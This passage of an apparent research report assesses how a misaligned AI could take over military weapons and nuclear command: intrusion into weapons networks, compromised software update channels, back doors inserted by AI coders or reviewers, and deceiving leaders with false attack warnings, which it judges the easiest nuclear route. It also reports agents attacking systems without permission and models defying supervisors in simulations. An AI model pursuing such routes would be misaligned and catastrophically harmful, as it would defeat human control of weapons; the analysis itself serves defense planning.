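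Many older weapons were designed with little protection against intrusion. In 2018, GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. Adding protection later is harder and more expensive than designing it in, and a secure new weapon may still be at risk if it connects to an insecure old one. Replacing the older weapons will be slow, since major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

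Weapons also contain parts from many suppliers. Some use commercial or open-source software and inherit its flaws. Others rely on industrial control equipment, which might run a ship's engines or fire suppression system. Manufacturers originally designed this equipment for places where everyone with access was trusted, so much of it had no security controls. Pentagon officials told GAO that program offices did not always know which of these components their weapons contained.

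Armed forces sometimes operate weapons for long periods with known security flaws because fixes can take a long time to test and install. One program was supposed to install fixes within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a fix could take months. This caution is reasonable, because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons can also receive updates only when they return to particular locations.

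### What physical isolation achieves

Air-gapping, which Fearon recommends for nuclear command networks, removes the direct connection that a distant intruder would use. It also makes lasting control difficult. An AI that got software onto an isolated computer could not see what happened next, correct its mistakes or send new orders, so it would have to plan everything in advance. The AI could not move onto the weapon itself either, because the most capable models need far more computing power than a missile or small drone carries.

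Few weapons are completely isolated. Crews load mission plans and updates into them, and their radios and radars receive signals from outside. GAO found that some weapons with no network connection of their own depended on other systems, such as electrical systems, that might connect to the public internet. Several program officials had cited the lack of a direct internet connection as a reason to think their weapons were safe.

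An intruder can also get around a network's isolation by entering the building. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's cyber program carried out nine physical security assessments and found weaknesses at multiple military facilities that would have let an intruder reach computer networks. An AI without a robot would have to get a person to go in, through persuasion, payment or deception.

Isolating drones from networks also reduces the number a misaligned AI could command, but it prevents their owners from coordinating thousands of them from one place. Armies could compromise by keeping drones disconnected in storage and linking them only for exercises and war. Under the high estimate, the United States would have 1.1 million networked drones in 2035, but with this compromise only a small number would be connected in peacetime. That number would rise in a crisis, when officers would have the least time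 to look for an intruder.

### What AI can now do

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with unusual hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A month later, some cybersecurity specialists thought fears of hacking with the model were overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

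Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos was much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws, because reports of new flaws had risen sharply but so had spending on the search for them.

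*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. A newer version of Mythos then became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Doubling every 4.7 months means an almost sixfold increase each year, so a weapon that goes a year without an update may face a much more capable attacker by the end of that year.

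An attacker who can break into browsers cannot necessarily break into weapons. Anyone can download a browser and practice on it, but an outsider cannot easily get a copy of a fighter jet's flight software. Weapons contain some commercial software, so they will share some of its flaws, but the attacker would still have to learn what the weapon contains and find a way to reach it.

AI agents have also tried to break into real systems. The misaligned agents described in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* targeted government websites and outside companies, not weapons. Because attempts can fail, these cases are weak evidence that an AI could get into a well-defended network. They are better evidence that an agent may attack a system without permission, though it might do so to finish a task rather than to gain power. A military AI that did this could cause serious harm whatever its motive.

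Breaking into some weapons may not take an advanced attacker. GAO's testers often succeeded because of poor basic security, such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. Better security practice would stop many simple attacks, but it might not stop an AI that can find previously unknown flaws.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense

The same models can find flaws for a weapon's owners to fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Owners have an advantage over outsiders because they can give an AI the design documents, let it practice on the real hardware, and start before the weapon enters service. But the Pentagon does not always have full access to its own weapons. GAO described one system that testers could not fully assess because parts of its networks and data belonged to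 the contractor.

The balance depends on how quickly owners can make repairs. Suppose attackers discover *f* usable flaws in a weapon each year, and its owners take *D* years to fix each one after the attackers find it. The average number of flaws open to attack at any moment is then

*N* = *f* × *D*.

If ten flaws are discovered in a weapon each year and each takes 21 days to repair, the weapon has about 0.6 open flaws on average. If each repair takes six months, the average is 5. If the discoveries come at random times, the weapon has no open flaws about 56 percent of the time with 21-day repairs, but less than 1 percent of the time with six-month repairs.

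If AI doubles the rate at which attackers find flaws and repairs get no faster, the number of open flaws doubles. AI helps defenders if it finds flaws before attackers do or speeds up repairs. It might write a fix in minutes, but people would still have to test it on an aircraft and install it across the fleet. Defenders will therefore probably gain most on command networks and cloud services, which they can update quickly, and least on old weapons in the field. That would help protect the systems that would be most useful for a misaligned AI to capture, because one command network can direct many weapons.

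Years of attacks by criminals and foreign states could also expose many flaws in these defenses before a misaligned AI attempted a takeover. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. But earlier attacks would improve security only if owners noticed them and made repairs, and if the AIs they used to find and fix flaws were not misaligned themselves.

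### What a successful intrusion would give an AI

Intrusion mainly helps with obedience, one of the four conditions for captured weapons to give power. Even there, the public evidence that an AI could disrupt weapons is stronger than the evidence that it could command them. GAO describes testers shutting down parts of systems and copying, changing or deleting data, but gives no example of a tester aiming and firing a weapon.

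An intruder could also keep owners from controlling their weapons for a while. In one test, the operators noticed the testers' intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore their system. However, the testers were not using a weapon to attack anyone. After the first unexplained strike, officers would have a strong reason to cut power and disconnect networks across the whole force, even if this disrupted their own operations.

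An AI that broke into a weapons network would still need a way to fuel aircraft, reload launchers and move short-range drones closer to a city. It could also break into supply systems and send false orders for fuel or ammunition, but people would have to deliver the supplies.

The AI would also need to get into many systems undetected. GAO notes that the weaknesses it describes were unique to each weapon, so breaking into one might not help with the next unless they shared software or a command network. If an AI needed hidden access to 20 separately defended systems, and defenders had a 5 percent chance of discovering it in each, it would have about a 36 percent chance of staying hidden in all 20. A single discovery could lead defenders to search the rest.

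## Shared software and updates as a single point of failure

Armed forces regularly send software updates to their weapons, and a single update can reach every weapon of one type. An AI that controlled the channel delivering these updates could change how a whole fleet behaves without breaking into any of the weapons. If it had to break into 20 separately defended systems instead, defenders would have 20 chances to catch it.

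### How software reaches a weapon

The details vary between weapons, but software generally passes through five stages, and the owners have to trust different people at each one.

| Stage | What happens | Whom the owners must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Programmers, often with AI, write and review the source code | The programmers, the reviewers and the suppliers of any borrowed code |
| Building | A server turns the source code into a program the weapon can run | The people who run the server and the makers of its tools |
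| Signing | An official or company adds a digital signature | Everyone who can use the signing key |
| Distribution | Networks or couriers take the program to bases | The people who decide which version goes where |
| Installation | A crew or a network loads the program, and the weapon checks the signature | The crew and the authors of the checking software |

To sign a program, the signer uses a secret cryptographic key to compute a signature from it. The weapon uses a matching public key to check that the signature came from the secret key and that nobody has changed the program since. This lets the weapon reject fake software from outsiders, but it does not show that the signed software is safe. If someone adds harmful code before signing, honest people at every later stage will help deliver it.

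In 2020, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program helps organizations manage their networks. They got into the system that built Orion and added the back door as it assembled new versions, so the programmers' source code still looked clean and SolarWinds signed the updates with its genuine key. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers spied further on a small share of those customers, including about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The first tainted updates went out in March, but nobody exposed the operation until December, when the security company FireEye found the back door while investigating a breach of its own network.

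The SolarWinds hack is good evidence that a malicious change can pass through a trusted update channel and go undetected for months. But the hackers wanted information, and stealing information is easier to hide than moving weapons.

### Why a fleet can fail all at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. A bug in the company's checking program had let the file through. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million computers crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive a repair over the network, so technicians had to fix them one at a time.

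An army could guard against this kind of accident by sending each update to a few machines first and waiting a day. This would not have stopped the SolarWinds hackers, because their back door gave customers no obvious sign of trouble for about nine months.

Robots that run the same software can all fail at once, which soldiers rarely do. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10 percent chance of obeying an order to attack the government, and each decides independently. About 100 would obey, and the chance that more than 150 would is less than one in a million. Now suppose 1,000 robots run one program, which has a 10 percent chance of obeying. The average is still 100 attackers, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 attack.

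Robots with the same hidden instruction could all act on it at the same moment, whereas persuading soldiers takes time and warns the people who might resist. This contrast has limits, because soldiers also influence each other, which coup plotters exploit, and robots that run the same program may behave differently if they have different sensors or have missed an update.

The CrowdStrike file only disabled computers. Making thousands of weapons carry out a coordinated attack would take software written for those weapons and probably tested on them. An AI that only wanted to disable the weapons could do so with much less development and testing.

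### The F-35 and the kill switch

A supplier can have power over a weapon without hiding anything in it. The United States controls most of the software of the F-35 fighter, which many U.S. allies fly. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare the data files that help each aircraft recognize the radars and missiles it may meet.

In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, some Europeans began to ask whether the F-35 had a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable it remotely. A spokesman for the German defense company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that this was more than a rumor. The Pentagon's F-35 office and Swiss and Belgian officials denied that such a switch exists, and nobody has published evidence of one.

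Critics of the F-35 have argued that Washington could weaken a foreign buyer's jets without a kill switch, by withholding updates. An F-35 that stopped receiving new data could still fly, but its pilots would become worse at recognizing new enemy defenses. Israel negotiated the right to add its own systems, but most foreign buyers depend on the United States for updates.

An AI in control of this channel could weaken several air forces at once by delaying the data or making it slightly wrong. It would have much more trouble using the F-35s, because they need pilots.

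### One network for an army

Command networks can create the same dependence among otherwise unrelated weapons. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Soldiers use them for planning, drone operations, radio communications and tracking forces. All of the applications center on Lattice, a software platform from the defense company Anduril.

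An early prototype of NGC2, the Army's battlefield communication system, had serious security problems. In a memo of September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports his finding that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. He also found that the Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One contained 25 severe flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2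 prototype* reports that he also blamed a "rush" to add features without real oversight.

These gaps would have helped an AI already installed on the network even more than they would have helped an intruder. An AI assistant with an ordinary user's account could have read everything on the network, and officers would have had no record to check afterward.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date, and its partner, the data company Palantir, said the Army had found no flaws in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said developers had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Axios reports that by August 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application before adding it to the network. During a test, monitoring software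 detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it. These accounts come from the Army and its contractors, who have an interest in showing progress, but the isolated application is a concrete sign of better security. Such monitoring is less likely to catch an application that behaves normally until an attack.

The Army is now spreading the network quickly. III Armored Corps in Texas is the first unit to replace an older network with it (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend it to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army also chose nine companies to build applications for it, for a total of $93.6 million (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

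Having many application companies gives limited protection when their software relies on a shared data layer. Two divisions tested the network with separate teams, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), both divisions will now use a common data layer, for which Anduril is responsible, and its tools for deploying software. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes this layer as the heart of the network. A fault in it could affect both divisions, whereas a fault in one application might affect only the units that use it.

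Fast updates leave attackers less time to use a known flaw, but they also leave testers less time to find a harmful change. Briefly's *The US Army says it's getting soldiers next-day fixes on new tech* reports that soldiers can get a correction the next day instead of waiting six months.

Most weapons on this network still need people to fire them. In a test at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions. The orders traveled digitally, but crews loaded and fired the guns. An AI that controlled the network could have sent the crews false targets but could not have fired the guns itself.

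### Maven and the models inside it

Palantir's Maven Smart System has concentrated command further up the hierarchy. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Every American regional command uses it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

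A Maven user can choose a target that an AI has detected, compare the weapons available, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. On the first day of the war in Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have managed before, according to CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With a team that small, far fewer people look at the evidence and might notice that something is wrong with it.

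Maven also uses large language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, to answer analysts' questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Until 2026 it used Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, for this work. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

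The Pentagon dropped Claude because Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

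Anthropic told the court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified networks, Newsday reports. It also said that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If these claims are true, the Pentagon had little to fear from remote interference by the company, but the company also could not have switched off a misaligned copy. The Pentagon would have had to notice the problem and remove the model itself.

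Removing Claude took months. By September 10, Michael said, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no effect on operations. The military can therefore replace a model it distrusts, at least when the model does not resist. In an emergency, the military would probably have to turn off Maven's language features and work more slowly until it had a replacement.

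Many military AI models still have little access. One official complained in September that on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, the AI could not read an inbox and users could not build agents. These limits may not last, since the platform's staff had already begun teaching sailors to build agents.

### When an AI writes or checks the code

An AI that writes a weapon's software gains access to the weapon at the first stage of the update channel. Its code runs with whatever permissions the program has, and the owners sign and distribute that code themselves. An AI that reviews software could similarly notice a dangerous flaw and approve the code anyway, which would be very hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

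CSIS thinks AI may already write some of Maven's code, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. AI may soon do more of the checking too. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* reports that a speaker urged the Army to use AI and automation to make software security much faster.

Human reviewers could catch some hidden flaws in AI-written changes, but they may become less careful. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and found that human oversight tends to weaken as AI agents prove useful. Operators read the agents' work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

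Hidden code would also have to survive later changes. If programmers rewrite a program every few weeks, they may delete a back door without noticing it. An AI with a permanent role in writing the program could reinsert it, but each attempt would give reviewers another chance to find it.

A language model inside a command system is harder to review than ordinary code because its behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, which no reviewer can read as instructions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that auditors may be unable to establish with confidence why such models make their decisions. When a supplier sends a new version of a model, the military can test how it behaves but cannot check it line by line.

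### How much several suppliers would help

Forethought recommends that militaries develop their systems with AI from several independent projects. The benefit depends on how much of a fleet a misaligned AI would need to control.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that any one supplier's update channel is compromised. With a single supplier, there is a 5 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. Now suppose that four independent suppliers each provide a quarter of it. The chance that at least one channel is compromised is

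1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%,

and the chance that two or more are compromised is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.4%.

The army is therefore much less likely to lose half of its fleet, but more likely to lose a quarter. On average it loses 5 percent of the fleet either way. Four suppliers are better if the rest of the fleet would fight the captured quarter. But if the other machines would stand still in a crisis, a quarter might be enough for a coup, and four suppliers would give an AI more ways to capture that much.

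The calculation also assumes that the suppliers fail independently. If all four use the same misaligned AI model to write and check their code, it could compromise every channel. The table keeps each supplier's risk at 5 percent but changes how much of it comes from the shared model.

| Arrangement | Lose at least a quarter | Lose half or more | Lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5% | 5% |
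| Four suppliers, no shared risk | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Four suppliers, 1% risk from a shared model | 16.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Four suppliers, 4% risk from a shared model | 7.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Four suppliers, all 5% from a shared model | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, having four suppliers gives no protection. Even a 1 percent shared risk raises the chance of losing everything from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 100. The 5 percent figure is invented, but the pattern would be similar for any small risk.

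The Pentagon now uses several models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael's main reason for using several was that the leading model changes often, but those changes could also tempt contractors to switch to the same leader. Forethought describes a military that has several AI advisers but mostly uses the most capable one. Whoever controls that adviser could use it to tell every officer at once that a coup has already succeeded. A supplier far ahead of the others might also be the only one with enough expertise to check its own AI.

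Rival armies might even share a model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two demonstrated command assistants, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT. Both are based on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download. They use different versions of Llama, and their developers trained them further, so a flaw in one may not exist in the other. But if the models in both armies were misaligned in the same way, China's forces would offer less protection against an AI that had taken control of America's forces.

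## Whether nuclear safeguards would stop an AI

An AI that controlled the software in a country's drones would still face major obstacles to firing the country's nuclear missiles. Nuclear-armed states have spent decades developing use control, the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They designed it to guard against thieves, accidents and disloyal officers, and some parts of it would work much better against an AI than others.

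American officials sum up their aim for nuclear weapons as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These goals conflict because any extra lock could fail in a war and block an ordered launch. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain in *The Finger on the Button* that states tend to accept looser controls when they care most about being able to launch.

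### The layers of use control

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public handbook, describes most of the American safeguards. The simplest is the two-person rule, which requires at least two trained people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The military screens these people with a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and reviews them periodically afterward. These safeguards depend entirely on people. They work well if an AI has bribed or deceived only one person, but less well if both rely on the same false information.

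Authentication shows that an order comes from the president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes a plastic card, known as the biscuit, which has a code that proves the president's identity but no launch codes. After the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command center turns it into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. This layer depends partly on machines to generate and transmit codes and partly on people to keep them secret, though President Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months.

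A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. These locks are mainly hardware, though newer ones also process codes electronically. Unclassified histories describe locks that take a 12-digit code and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. With ten guesses, an AI would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding the code, so it would have to get it from people or from the systems that store it. American missile crews also need a code from outside before they can launch.

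Coded locks protect a weapon mainly before the president authorizes its use. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited nuclear strike, when commanders need more flexibility.

Some American weapons, but not all, have further defenses against theft. A crew can disable a warhead by hand, and a hardware system can automatically damage vital parts if it detects tampering.

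Another piece of hardware, the trajectory sensor, keeps a warhead inert until it has been through a real flight, so a warhead sitting in a bunker stays inert. The sensor uses instruments such as accelerometers to detect the pattern of a ballistic missile's flight as it rises through the atmosphere, crosses space and comes down again.

The last layer is a set of devices that fail safe. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. Two switches called stronglinks control the openings in this barrier, and each closes only when it receives its own distinctive pattern of electrical pulses. A person has to enter one pattern because the weapon does not store it, and the trajectory sensor usually supplies the other. A fire or crash severe enough to break a stronglink should first destroy a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode.

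American designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any single accident. A software fault elsewhere in the system is therefore very unlikely to set off a warhead in storage, but these limits do not measure how well the safety devices would work against an adversary who had studied the design.

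### How nuclear states differ

In 2007, the British government revealed that its nuclear weapons had no permissive action links, which are coded locks, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*. It had declined to say in 1995 whether they did (Hansard, 1995). Until 1998, Britain also had nuclear bombs for aircraft, which crews armed using a lock and key like those on bicycles. All its nuclear weapons are now on submarines, and a commander with the crew's support can launch them without receiving a code. The Ministry of Defence argued that coded locks are irrelevant on a submarine because so many people have to act together.

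British missiles have no unlocking code for an AI to steal, but if an AI convinced a submarine's crew that an order was genuine, no lock would stop them from firing. Each prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine commander with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. To exploit these letters, an AI would have to make a crew believe that such an attack had happened. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a former senior official in the Ministry of Defence, describes a communications system with many paths, frequencies and backups, which would make it hard to fake a loss of contact with the government.

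In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the launch authorization together. Outsiders do not know whether the other two could block the president. Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-era backup for launching a retaliatory strike after an attack has killed the country's leaders. According to Lewis and Tertrais, it works only if the authorities have activated it, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian territory, and all contact with political and military leaders has been lost. Officers can then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the nuclear forces.

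Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suspect that weaker states that are falling behind might find automation attractive. But Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the Soviet system Perimeter from a fully automatic Dead Hand, which Soviet planners considered in the 1980s but never put into use. Perimeter still relies on officers, but they would have little information besides sensor readings and silence from their leaders. An AI that could fake both might find these officers easier to deceive than a president who can call other people.

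France protects its nuclear weapons with coded locks and a separate chain of people, usually from a special unit of the national gendarmerie, who verify every order. Such a chain is useful against an AI as long as it does not depend on the same computers as the chain of command it checks.

In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais reported that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles and might send separate commands for each. This is a strong safeguard because many people have to cooperate before a missile is ready. But a submarine on patrol has to carry missiles with their warheads already attached, so it lacks this safeguard. India has traditionally stored its warheads separately too, and its new missile submarines raise the same problem.

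Lewis and Tertrais list Pakistan among the countries known to have coded locks, though little is public about how they work. Even less is known about North Korea's safeguards. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. It is unclear whether machines would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders. Either way, a false report of an attack could be especially dangerous there. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* cautions that secrecy limits what outside researchers can claim about any country's system.

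### Three routes to a nuclear explosion

A misaligned AI could try to seize a weapon and set it off, forge an order that crews would accept, or mislead the people who can give a real order. The table shows which American safeguards would hinder it.

| Safeguard | Depends mainly on | Seizing a weapon | Forging an order | Misleading leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and the two-person rule | People | Yes | Partly | No |
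| Authentication codes | People and software | No | Yes | No |
| Coded locks | Hardware and secret codes | Yes | Yes, unless the AI has the codes | No |
| Trajectory sensor | Hardware | Yes, unless the AI can launch the missile | No | No |
| Stronglinks and weaklinks | Hardware | Partly | No | No |

Seizing a weapon is the hardest route. An AI would need people or robots to get past armed guards, and it could not arm the seized weapon by sending messages over a network. It might still try to frighten governments with a weapon it could not set off, but that would be a form of bargaining.

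To forge an order, an AI would need valid codes, which people keep on sealed cards and in protected systems. An AI that the military had installed in the system for sending orders would have a better chance of getting them than an intruder. If it managed to forge an order, the crews might carry it out, because their job is to check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise.

The voting system for American land-based missiles shows how little a few refusals might achieve. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and only two crews have to turn their keys for all the missiles in the order to launch. Suppose a forged order has valid codes but looks suspicious, and each crew refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least two crews launch is

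1 − *q*⁵ − 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*).

If each crew has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the launch goes ahead 81 percent of the time. If the chance of refusing is 80 percent, it still goes ahead 26 percent of the time. So although the system normally prevents one rogue crew from starting a war, a few crews that refuse may not be enough to stop a launch. Lewis and Tertrais add that in some circumstances a single crew can launch up to 50 missiles.

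Equipment failures can also leave crews unable to monitor their missiles. In October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly an hour. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly installed circuit card in an underground computer. The missiles did not unlock, and launching them would still have taken valid codes. But during the outage, the crews would have had trouble noticing or stopping someone else's attempt to launch them.

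### Why misleading leaders is the easiest route

None of the safeguards tests whether the president's reasons for ordering a launch are true. If an AI convinced the president that a nuclear attack was under way, the president might give a real order with real codes. The coded locks would then open, the crews would find the order authentic, and the warheads would go through a real flight.

The president would also have very little time. Knight-Boyle explains that satellites detect a missile's heat almost immediately, and that officers could notify the president within minutes. Ground radars might confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide before the attack threatened the country's ability to respond, so the president might have to decide before the radars confirmed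 the attack. Land-based missiles could then leave their silos as little as two minutes after their crews received the order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, worries that the presidential launch procedure could push a president into retaliating in haste, even without an AI trying to cause a war. The president can also choose to wait, so an AI would have to make waiting seem more dangerous than launching, perhaps by influencing the advice the president receives as well as the warning of an attack.

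The main defense against a false warning is to compare data from satellites and radars, which detect missiles in different ways. This worked in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The screens showed a massive Soviet attack, and fighter aircraft took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A misaligned AI would try to make these checks agree with the false warning, so the 1979 case is better evidence that people can catch an accident than a deliberate deception.

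Officers and presidents also judge a warning by whether an attack seems plausible. Suppose the warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is *p*, the chance that a warning is real is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

A warning would be real only about 1 percent of the time in calm periods, when *p* might be one in a million, but 99 percent of the time in a severe crisis, when *p* might be one in a hundred. A sensible president would therefore doubt a warning on a quiet day but might believe the same data in a crisis. An AI able to deceive leaders could also make a crisis worse before it faked a warning. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks on parts of the command system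 could look like the start of an attack, and that officials might blame the wrong country.

Even AI advisers that aren't trying to mislead anyone might give dangerous advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors' commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now out of date, and choosing an action in a simulation is much easier than advising a real president, so the results are more useful as a reason to test current models than as a forecast of their behavior.

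Misleading leaders into launching nuclear weapons would also give an AI much less power than controlling the arsenal itself. People would still choose the targets, so the AI could not aim the weapons freely or fire some and keep the rest in reserve. The war would probably leave human survivors, as RAND's team found, and could destroy the power plants and data centers the AI needed. The AI would therefore have little reason to start a war unless it could survive the damage or expected people to shut it down anyway.

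### Promises of human control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that Britain, France and the United States had earlier made a similar commitment. Their commitment also covered actions critical to "informing" a decision, which could include warning and advice.

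The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* summarized national commitments on human control of nuclear weapons as of July 2026. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a person in the loop in all cases, for both informing and executing those decisions. Russia said that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and China called for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The summary lists no commitment from North Korea or Israel.

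These statements share a principle but lack an agreed definition. The association found no agreed limits on how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop".

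A promise to keep people involved in launch decisions would help most against an AI that tried to launch weapons by itself. It would help much less against an AI that misled those people, because a deceived president would still be making the decision. The promises to keep people involved in informing the president are more relevant to deception, but they might allow an officer to approve an AI's summary without seeing the data behind it.

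### More software in nuclear command

The American nuclear command system has more than 250 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft, telephone lines and command posts. Cortino and Murphy explain that the military built it up piece by piece and last upgraded it significantly in the 1980s. The military is now replacing the warning satellites, communications satellites and airborne command posts. The new communications will rely on internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been tested for every wartime condition.

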